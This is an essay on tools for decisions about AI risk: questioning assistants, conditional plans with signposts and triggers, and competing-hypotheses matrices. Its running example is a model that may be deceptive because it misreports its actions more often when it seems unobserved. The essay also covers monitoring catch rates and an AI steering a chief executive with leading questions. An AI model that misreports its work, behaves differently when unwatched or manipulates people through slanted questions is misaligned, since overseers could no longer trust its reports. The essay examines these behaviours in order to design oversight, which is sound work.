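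Gousopoulos's study is weak evidence for having AI ask questions instead of giving answers. No group had an AI that gave answers, so the experiment compares a questioning AI with printed questions and lessons. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so a good teacher or a lively class could account for part of the difference. In the AI group, students who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources improved more, but keen students probably do both. It is also hard to believe that no rating fell in any of the 1,890 before-and-after pairs across the three groups. Students' performance varies from day to day and graders are inconsistent, so some scores should have dropped by chance. Graders who could tell which worksheets came later might produce such a pattern, though there may be another explanation.

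### What spine specialists thought

There is even less evidence from professionals who make difficult decisions. Fischer and colleagues built a prototype, modelled on a system already in clinical use, for choosing treatments for chronic back pain. They interviewed six spine specialists about the prototype, which showed predictions for three treatments alongside a question.

Some of the questions were quite informative. One was whether a patient's expectation of recovery could be changed from "no" to "yes", with a note that this would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. A clinician reading this learns which factor matters and might try to change it before operating. A comparable question for the chief executive would be "Could an outside team test your monitoring before the next run?", followed by what such a test could reveal.

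The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much. They already asked about previous surgery routinely, and they considered some other factors, such as the patient's age, less important. They thought questions could be useful as reminders late in the day, when attention slips, and for novices who might otherwise follow the prediction. They thought a good question should concern something outside the clinician's standard reasoning, and that the clinician must be able to answer it and act on the answer.

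All of these conditions are hard to meet at once. A chief executive has thought about competitors for years and will find most questions about them obvious. Questions about interpretability will be less familiar, but the chief executive may not be able to answer them. Useful questions, such as what the safety team's own estimate is, are easy to answer once somebody thinks of them. An AI that doesn't know the company will struggle to think of them. Fischer and colleagues also expect relevant questions to be harder to generate in open-ended conversations, where the AI has no prediction system to draw on.

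Interviews with six people about a prototype cannot show whether it improves decisions. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) reports a controlled experiment in which 80 people reflected more often with an assistant that asked questions than with the alternatives, but more reflection may not lead to better choices. The case for asking ministers and chief executives questions instead of giving them answers therefore rests mostly on the argument about learning, and there is little direct evidence from people in such jobs.

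### Leading questions

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked them to estimate the cars' speed. People who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other gave higher speeds than people who were asked the same question with the verb "hit".

An AI could push a company's chief executive to pause by asking, "How would you explain to the public that you ignored your safety team's warning?" It could push for continuing by asking, "How would you explain to your staff that you gave up the lead over a few unproven anomalies?" Each question contains a verdict that is harder to argue with than "I would pause," because the chief executive may accept it without noticing that there was anything to dispute.

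One of the styles that Sabouri and colleagues tested was deliberately misleading. For the claim that *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, the advice noted that the production company mainly works there and asked, "Won't they use the set in Los Angeles to film the series?" The story takes place in New York. Accuracy still improved a little under this style, and one participant suspected that the question was "trying to confuse me". But the claims were mostly false, so suspicion usually led to the right answer. Trivia players who had already been tricked also had more reason to be suspicious than a chief executive whose assistant has been helpful all year.

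A question can also mislead by accident. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions about patients, a few of the questions mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. An AI that asks "Why did the model switch off its logging?" may send a safety team looking for a motive when nothing had switched it off. People who are used to checking an AI's answers for invented facts may not think to check its questions.

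The choice of questions can steer a person even if each one is fair. If they all concern the dangers of continuing, the chief executive will spend the conversation thinking about those dangers. The list of biases in Forethought's ideal answer had this problem. A simple safeguard is to ask questions in pairs, such as "What would make you regret continuing?" and "What would make you regret pausing?" The AI can also state any factual premise, with its source, before asking about it. Leading questions do the most damage when the AI has a preference it hasn't disclosed and the person can't check its premises. They matter less when the AI has already said which way it leans, because the chief executive can then treat its questions as arguments.

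### People who want an answer

Many participants in the trivia experiment disliked being questioned, and one wanted advice with "no questions after". Yet on average they ranked Socratic questions about level with direct answers. They gave a much lower ranking to a style that stated a fact and then raised a series of doubts about it. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, participants were asked whether Narrows, his actual birthplace, was part of Atlanta, and whether he could have been born in the country of Georgia. One participant wrote, "I eventually stopped reading the doubtful questions." Irritation may therefore depend less on being questioned than on whether the questions seem to help people reach an answer.

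The complaint is justified when the decision is routine, when there is no time, or when the AI is withholding an answer it plainly knows. If the AI has read every log and is nearly sure that the model is deceptive, asking "Have you considered that the model might be deceptive?" is evasive, and the AI should say what it found. The complaint is weaker in the pause question, because a few questions take minutes while the pause would last 90 days, and because the chief executive wrote to the AI to "think through" the situation. Even so, an irritated chief executive can get a verdict from another chatbot in seconds.

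Sabouri and colleagues recommend making this kind of friction "legible", so that people understand why the AI is slowing them down and what comes next. They also suggest a "reflection mode" that users can choose for themselves. For the pause question, the AI might begin:

> I have three questions, because the choice seems to depend on things you know and I don't. They should take about ten minutes. You can ask for my view at any point.

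A chief executive who reads this at eleven at night will probably ask for the AI's view at once. But the spine specialists thought a reminder might be useful at that hour, so the AI could give its view and add one question about whether anyone has asked the safety team for its estimate.

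## The case for conditional plans with signposts

A chief executive makes a small conditional plan by deciding to stop training if the false reports continue after the team fixes the logging bug. A fuller plan describes several scenarios, gives an action for each, and lists the signposts and triggers that show when to switch.

The main attraction of a conditional plan is that advisers can write it before anyone knows whether the model is deceptive, whereas a verdict relies on the adviser's present guess. The plan does rely on somebody recognising the answer later. It also sets the standard of evidence before anyone has a stake in the result. When a worrying test result comes in, the company may be a week from a launch, and its managers will easily find reasons to dismiss it. That will be harder if they signed a plan months earlier specifying how they would respond to that result.

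Psychologists have good evidence that such plans help individuals. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans such as "if it is Monday at seven, I will go running". People who made them reached their goals considerably more often than people who had only resolved to. The trigger in a plan like this is clear, and nobody has a financial reason to deny it. In a company, people can dispute whether a trigger has fired, and some of them will want to, so this evidence applies only loosely to the pause question.

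### Finding the weak assumptions

A plan needs signposts for whatever could prove it wrong. Planners at RAND, an American research institute, developed a procedure for finding these weak points while working for the US Army. James Dewar and his colleagues described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Its five steps can be applied to a plan to continue training under close monitoring:

1. List the assumptions whose failure would change the plan. One is that the monitoring would catch a deceptive model.
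2. Pick out those that could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. Only the team that built the monitoring has tested it, so this one could.
3. Define signposts that would show an assumption failing. Here, an outside group could train some models to deceive and count how many the monitoring misses.
4. Choose "shaping actions", which make failure less likely, such as giving the monitoring team more staff.
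5. Choose "hedging actions", which prepare for failure anyway. The company could keep its last trusted model ready to take over.

The hedge also makes the trigger more believable. If stopping the new model would shut down half the business, everyone knows the chief executive will look for a way around the plan.

An AI could help most with the first step, because people who have worked on a plan for months stop noticing its assumptions. The AI will still miss any assumption it shares with them.

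### Searching for conditions of failure

Robust decision making, another RAND method, uses computers to look for weak points in a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures without first deciding which is likely. An algorithm then searches for simple conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails, and the analysts revise the plan and test it again. When Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in southern California, they found its plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the region became drier, climate change cut the water it imported, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could watch for that combination without predicting the climate.

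The same search works on the numbers from the decision map, where p was the chance of deception, C the cost of pausing, L the loss from a deceptive model and r the share of that loss a pause would avert. Let d be the share of the loss that monitoring would avert if the company continued. Continuing then has an expected loss of p(1 − d)L instead of pL, so it is the worse plan when:

p(r − d)L > C

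Within the earlier ranges, continuing compares worst when p (30%), r (0.8) and L (400) are at their highest and C (8) is at its lowest. Even then, continuing is the worse option only if d is below about 0.73. So if monitoring would avert three quarters of the loss, continuing is better in every future within these ranges. The directors therefore need to test the monitoring, but they no longer need to agree on the chance of deception.

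That test would have to be hard, since models that researchers trained to deceive may be easier to catch than a model that learned to deceive by itself. The search also covers only the futures that someone included. This formula, for example, leaves out the possibility that monitoring slows the company so much that it loses its lead anyway.

### Actions with a sell-by date

A Dutch dyke that is high enough today may be too low in 2060 or 2090, depending on how fast the sea rises. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat proposed a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty and tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies the Netherlands with fresh water.

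The planners first describe the system, their objectives and the main uncertainties. They compare the objectives with what would happen in each scenario without new action, and look for actions to close the gaps. For each action they estimate a "sell-by date", the point at which it will no longer meet the objectives, which varies by scenario. They then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, on which each line ends where an action expires and the stations show where to change to another. After choosing a preferred route, they add actions to keep it open, as well as signposts and triggers for changing route. Finally, they write up the plan, start it, and monitor the signposts.

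The method's most useful lesson for AI policy concerns the gap between a trigger and the point of failure. New dykes take years to build, so the trigger has to fire years before the old ones become too low. If conditions change at a steady speed, the rule is:

trigger = point of failure − (speed of change × time needed to prepare)

Anyone who underestimates the speed will set the trigger too late.

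### A plan for a minister

Suppose a minister asks an AI whether to make AI companies get outside approval for large training runs now that AI does so much of their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part of what Anthropic measured, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

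The AI might describe three scenarios. If people still lead most of the research, the government needs only regular reports. If AI leads most of it and oversight keeps up, large training runs need outside approval. If oversight falls behind, AI agents should lose the power to start training runs. In the following plan, the current levels come from Anthropic, but the triggers are invented.

| Indicator | Current level | Trigger | Action | Data owner | Review date |
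|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research and development that AI leads | 26% in August | 50% in any month | Large training runs need outside approval | The company, with evaluators re-rating a random sample | Monthly; reconsider the trigger on 1 March 2027 |
| Share of research computing power spent on safety | about 6% in one week of July | below 5% over a quarter | The company must defend its allocation in public | The company, checked against data-centre records | 1 April 2027 |
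| Share of planted harmful actions that monitoring catches | not yet measured for this plan | below 95% | Agents lose permission to start training runs that day | Outside evaluators | Weekly |

The last two rows are there because a high AI-led share isn't dangerous in itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues for tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether oversight can keep pace. Anthropic publishes a figure on oversight. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly 21,000. But a rise in that rate could mean the agents were behaving worse or the monitor had improved, so the plan uses planted actions, for which the evaluators know the right answer.

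The 50% trigger depends partly on a value judgment about how much control people should keep. It also needs to leave enough time to act. If we take the February figure as 1%, a straight line through Anthropic's two estimates rises by about four points a month and reaches 50% around February 2027. An S-shaped curve, the pattern many new technologies follow as they spread, reaches 50% in October 2026. A minister who adopted the plan in December could not tell from these two figures alone whether its main trigger had already been met.

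If the government needs four months to set up an approval system, it should start when the share reaches 33% on the straight line. On the S-curve, it should have started around June, when the share would have reached about 9%. It makes sense to begin the cheap preparations now, such as hiring evaluators and drafting the rules, and to wait for the trigger before taking the expensive step of enforcing the rules.

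Recent progress is another reason to plan for several speeds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speedup of AI research at Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. A government that had planned only for that scenario's speed would already be behind. But Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck, so the plan should also include a slow scenario, with a date on which unused emergency powers expire.

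### Signposts that miss

Governments have often used computing power as a signpost. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number as its threshold. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that in September 2026 Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

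Three months later Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A trigger at that level would have missed those models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than that. The trigger may therefore have caught the strongest models and missed others close behind.

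The threshold will also become outdated. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A trigger meant to track the capability has to fall at the same rate, but a legislature is unlikely to vote on a new number every year.

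Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different signpost, "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so it avoids the problem with 10^26. Under his conditional plan for the whole industry, companies would agree on loss limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

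But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. He also cites Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. So a signpost that worked well before anyone depended on it can stop working once it becomes a limit.

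The rate at which loss falls can also change without warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss would reach a limit 0.1 below its current level in less than eight months, rather than four and a half years.

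### False alarms and late data

A trigger can also fire when nothing is wrong. Suppose the safety team tests the model weekly, and an honest model has a 5% chance of failing each test. Over a 90-day plan with 13 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. After two or three false alarms, the managers will stop taking the trigger seriously.

Requiring two failures in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but it gives a dangerous model more time. If a deceptive model fails each test 80% of the time, the team would catch it after 1.25 weeks on average with the single-failure rule and 2.8 weeks with the two-failure rule. The company could use both rules. It could restrict the model's permissions for a few days after one failure, which would do little harm, and stop the training run after a second failure in a row.

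A signpost can also change for reasons other than the one it is meant to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A trigger meant to detect AI speeding up AI research, set at a doubling of the rate of progress, would nearly have fired then, long before Claude led much research. The trigger has to specify the cause of the speedup as well as its size, and the cause is harder to measure.

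Even the speed of AI progress is open to dispute. Suppose that a company's best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20. But somebody could redraw the scale so that the three models score 100, 120 and 140. Their order would stay the same, but the doubling would disappear. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. Triggers tied to particular events, such as a model completing a named attack, avoid this problem, though they can still come too late if the tests are slow.

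### Companies' if-then commitments

AI companies already have conditional plans. An "if-then commitment", a term Holden Karnofsky popularised in 2024, is a promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks built on this idea.

Some triggers have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026 after it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic also sets itself dated goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own judgment, it met one of them almost three months early. That goal was to find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as its outside bounty hunters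 do.

The most revealing case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for progress to double, so that one year brings what would normally take two, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

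METR's wider assessment, published the same day in November, put the acceleration at a factor of roughly two. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A trigger set at two could have fired or not, depending on the method. AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

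Acting on expectations is reasonable when data arrives late. Zinner found that Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

Once the trigger was met, the required response was fairly mild. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publishing risk reports for outside review. These are real precautions, but they do not include a pause. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The current policy puts more demanding measures in a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

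The policy has also changed often. Anthropic lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, each with a marked-up copy. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Some revisions are justified. For example, a company that had set a trigger at 10^26 operations ought to change it. A revision is suspicious when the indicator is already close to the trigger. A plan could require the company to announce any change three months ahead, unless the change makes the trigger stricter.

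### When companies report on themselves

In most of these cases the company that would have to slow down also produced the data. If approval becomes compulsory once AI leads half the research, a company will be tempted to record a borderline project as one on which AI merely "collaborated". But it might also want to report a high figure for AI-led research, because investors may like hearing that AI is speeding up its work. A minister can't easily tell which temptation is stronger.

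Secrecy makes checking harder, and companies often have the best reasons to hide the figures that would be most useful as signposts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki on a similar worry about publishing OpenAI's loss figures, which show competitors where the company stands. He decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that worry.

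Outside evaluators working inside a company could see its data without publishing it. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them. That would help more with false reporting than with comparing companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks, among other things, how much its staff use AI agents relative to the cost of human labour, and how many experiments they run. A minister could not set one trigger for both companies until they measured the same thing.

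### Scenario planning on tap

A good conditional plan takes experts weeks of work, which is why few leaders have one. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes to automate much of this work with "scenario planning on tap". A user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors, then simulates them step by step as players in a role-playing game, with an AI "game master" judging what their decisions lead to. After hundreds of runs, it reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments affected the outcome most. For the pause question, it might show that most bad outcomes began with a rival learning of the pause from a leak, which would suggest telling the rival first.

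Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible but acknowledges that it would be hard to validate. A scenario about 2030 can't be checked until then. Developers could test the system on historical cases or compare its near-term results with forecasts, but neither would fully show whether it had captured how the world works or only produced coherent stories. A bias in the game master would also affect every run. If the game master always makes rivals refuse to cooperate, an offer to pause will fail in every one of 500 simulations, and a chief executive could easily mistake these for 500 independent pieces of evidence.

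Professionals have similar doubts. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, drew on the views of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. They valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive work, and many worried that it invents facts and tends to draw on existing knowledge when the task is to imagine something new. These opinions are about 2025's tools, and today's models are much better, but a more fluent model could also make a poor scenario more convincing.

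A reader with experience in scenario planning raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*. The reader argued that much of the value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. If an AI does it for them, leaders may lose the skill of imagining futures, future generations may feel more remote to them, and options that depend on what only insiders know may never come up. In the British civil service, for example, many policymakers are trained in these methods, and that training might come to look like an unnecessary expense. The reader did not think these problems were fatal to the idea.

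The objection is strongest for the choice of triggers. An AI can quickly suggest 50%, but a minister who hasn't argued about the number has little reason to stand by it when a company's chief executive calls to say the rating was wrong. Researchers would have to measure separately whether people learn from such exercises. In the meantime, the AI could do the preparation and leave the argument to the minister and her officials. It might draft the scenarios, then play the company, the rival and the press while they respond to a report that the share has reached 52%. They may discover that nobody in the government has the legal power to stop a training run, while there is still time to fix that.

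## The case for structured analytic techniques

When a signpost changes, someone has to work out why. If the rate of false reports passes its trigger level, the model may be deceiving its developers, but a training bug or faulty tests could produce the same rate. Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations like these, and structured analytic techniques are meant to help them.

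Supporters argue that a fixed procedure shows each step of an analysis, so readers can find the step they disagree with. A chief executive who reads "the model is probably not deceptive" can only accept or doubt the whole sentence. With a worksheet, the chief executive can point to one rating, ask the safety team to defend it, and see whether the conclusion changes without it. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the same benefit: readers who can follow an analyst's logic can challenge the conclusion with their own assumptions and information. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who devised the best-known technique, recommended it for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail".

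### How the techniques spread

Heuer first wrote about these problems in articles for CIA colleagues from 1978 to 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects those articles. In the preface, he explains that he translated psychologists' experiments on incomplete and ambiguous information into language analysts could use. He worried especially about confirmation bias, in which people settle on an explanation early and then mostly notice what supports it.

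For years, analysts could choose whether to use the techniques. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned up none of the weapons that the agencies had described. Official reviews put part of the blame on analysts' reasoning. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that a 2004 American law made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work, and that Britain and other Western countries carried out similar reforms. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) records that the agency based its foundation courses on the techniques. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as a help with problems that include "the inherent limitations of the human mind".

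The aluminium tubes in the 2002 estimate on Iraq show what reformers hoped to gain. Iraq had wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. A worksheet would have had a column for rockets beside the one for nuclear centrifuges, and a reader in the White House could have seen how well the analysts thought the tubes suited each use. But the CIA's analysts had considered the rocket explanation and rejected it, so a worksheet might only have recorded their mistake more clearly.

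The agencies adopted the techniques without testing them much. Heuer himself noted in 2009 that no part of the American intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Heuer's technique, usually shortened to ACH, has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations, or hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
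3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the smallest total of contradictions is the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
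7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the other hypotheses are.
8. Name future observations that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

The matrix below covers five invented findings, three of them from the earlier worksheet on the pause question. Ratings run from −2 (strongly contradicts) to 2 (strongly fits). "Training bug" means an error in training taught the model to report success out of habit, with no aim of misleading anyone.

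| Finding | Deception | Training bug | Test artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreports some of its actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It misreports more often when nobody seems to be checking | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| The false reports vanish when testers reword the task | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| They began after a change in how training rewards success | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| An outside team's tests find them too | 1 | 1 | −2 |
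| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−4** |

Step 4 removes the top row because it fits every explanation equally well. The training bug then ranks first, followed closely by deception, with a test artefact last.

Suppose the head of interpretability objects to the −2 under deception. She says the new wording may have made the task look like a test, and a deceptive model would behave well on a test. If that rating rises to 0, nothing in the matrix contradicts deception, and it becomes the top-ranked explanation. The company now knows that its answer depends on one cell, and it can investigate by rewording the task in ways that don't resemble a test. The same disagreement could easily have gone unnoticed in a paragraph of prose. For step 8, the team could agree to doubt the training-bug explanation if the false reports continue in a model trained with the corrected reward.

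The matrix's hypotheses should exclude one another, but a badly designed reward could itself teach a model to deceive, so the middle column depends on a definition that may be hard to apply. The matrix also has no row for how common deceptive models are, and if they are very rare, deception may be unlikely even when it scores best.

### Strong support counts for nothing

Step 5 has a more serious flaw, which Mandel and colleagues illustrate with two sets of ratings. Applied to the pause question, they might look like this:

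| Hypothesis | Ratings of five findings | Negative ratings only | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Test artefact | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 |

Four findings point strongly to deception and one points strongly against it. Hardly anything supports the hypothesis of a test artefact, yet ACH ranks it first because the method counts only the evidence against each hypothesis.

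Heuer's rule may come from the philosopher Karl Popper's point that observations can refute a general theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But "this model is deceptive" is a claim about a particular case, and one conflicting finding will seldom refute it. The rule does help with one problem. A clever deceiver could produce almost any pattern of behaviour, so counting every finding that fits would favour deception too easily. The weight of evidence, described in the case for decision maps, deals with that problem without discarding supporting findings, because it compares how probable a finding is under each explanation.

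The ratings have no fixed meaning either. Suppose two engineers agree that five findings mildly contradict deception and three contradict a training bug somewhat more strongly. Both rate each of the five −1, so deception scores −5. One engineer uses −2 freely, gives it to each of the other three for a total of −6, and concludes that deception is more likely. The other reserves −2 for nearly conclusive evidence, scores the bug at −3, and concludes that the bug is more likely. Official instructions also differ enough to describe different methods under the same name. Britain's Ministry of Defence has told its analysts to score how probable each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and then to add up all the scores.

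### Assumptions and imagined failures

Other techniques don't use scores. In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one. The planning method that RAND developed for the US Army starts in a similar way, but it examines a plan rather than a belief. For the matrix above, analysts might ask why everyone assumes that the outside team's tests were independent. If that team borrowed the company's test code, the −2 under "test artefact" should probably be 0.

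In a *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its decision has already failed, and each member writes down the reasons before anyone speaks. The chief executive might begin, "It is June, we carried on training, and the model has been hiding its mistakes for months. What did we miss?" A junior engineer can then raise a doubt without seeming to oppose the plan. Official lists of techniques also include devil's advocacy, but its weakness, as in any debate, is that the dissenter may not believe the objections they raise.

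### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half had just finished a half-day of training in ACH and had to use it. The others could work as they liked.

The analysts read about a captive who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent of one another, probability theory gives 46% for the Conda tribe and 31%, 15% and 8% for the others. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a second paper on the same experiment, examines what the analysts wrote while they worked.

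| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Random guesses would have missed by 33 points on average, so neither group did well. The difference in error between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm. ACH made analysts much better at judging which evidence was useful, but this did not make their probability estimates more accurate.

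Simple arithmetic helped far more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error of all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures across the whole group reduced it to 9, 61% below the original error. Averaging the figures of as few as three analysts produced most of that further gain. Some of the improvement came simply from removing extreme values, since averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much. But unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' figures also put the tribes in a more accurate order.

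A safety team could adjust and average its members' probability estimates in minutes. If an engineer gives deception 50%, a training bug 40% and a test artefact 30%, the total is 120%. Dividing each figure by 1.2 gives about 42%, 33% and 25%, which the team can average with the adjusted figures of two colleagues. The average will still be wrong if all three people have made the same mistake.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence that looked more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants graded for reliability. The cases formed mirror-image pairs, so a consistent person would have given mirror-image answers. People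 who used ACH were off by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When ACH users considered evidence no better than a coin toss, they still gave it about a third of the weight of perfect evidence. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer thought. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets who compared pairs of hypotheses, about two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine participants relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH requires. Three of those nine responded properly when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with nearly everyone who weighed both sides.

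Even the matrix layout that Heuer recommended, with hypotheses as columns, may be a mistake. In a study of 161 students and staff at a British university, most of those who saw the hypotheses as columns relied on the supporting evidence, while most of those who saw them as rows took contradicting evidence into account. Swapping the rows and columns is easy, but the evidence for it so far is one result from one kind of puzzle.

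A few findings are more favourable. Artner and colleagues mention a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. Stephen Coulthart judged ACH effective in a 2017 review, but Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the earlier experiments were small and often lacked proper control groups.

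Defenders of ACH can reasonably object that real cases are nothing like the tribes task. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. But the task supplied all four hypotheses and every relevant fact, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is the purpose of step 1. Thinking of the right explanation may be the hardest part of the pause question.

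### An accurate analyst or a checkable document

A technique can make analysts' mistakes easier to find even if it doesn't make the analysts more accurate. The experiments measured almost only accuracy, consistency and bias, and none tested whether readers could find the errors in a finished matrix. Researchers could easily test this by planting an error in an analysis, giving it to some officials as a matrix and to others as prose, and counting how many in each group find it.

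Dhami and colleagues came closest to such a test when they examined analysts' written work. They could compare the final conclusion with the working for all 25 analysts who used ACH, but for only 16 of the 25 who did not. The technique left more to check, though the comparison is a little unfair because the ACH group had instructions to write out each step and the others had two blank pages.

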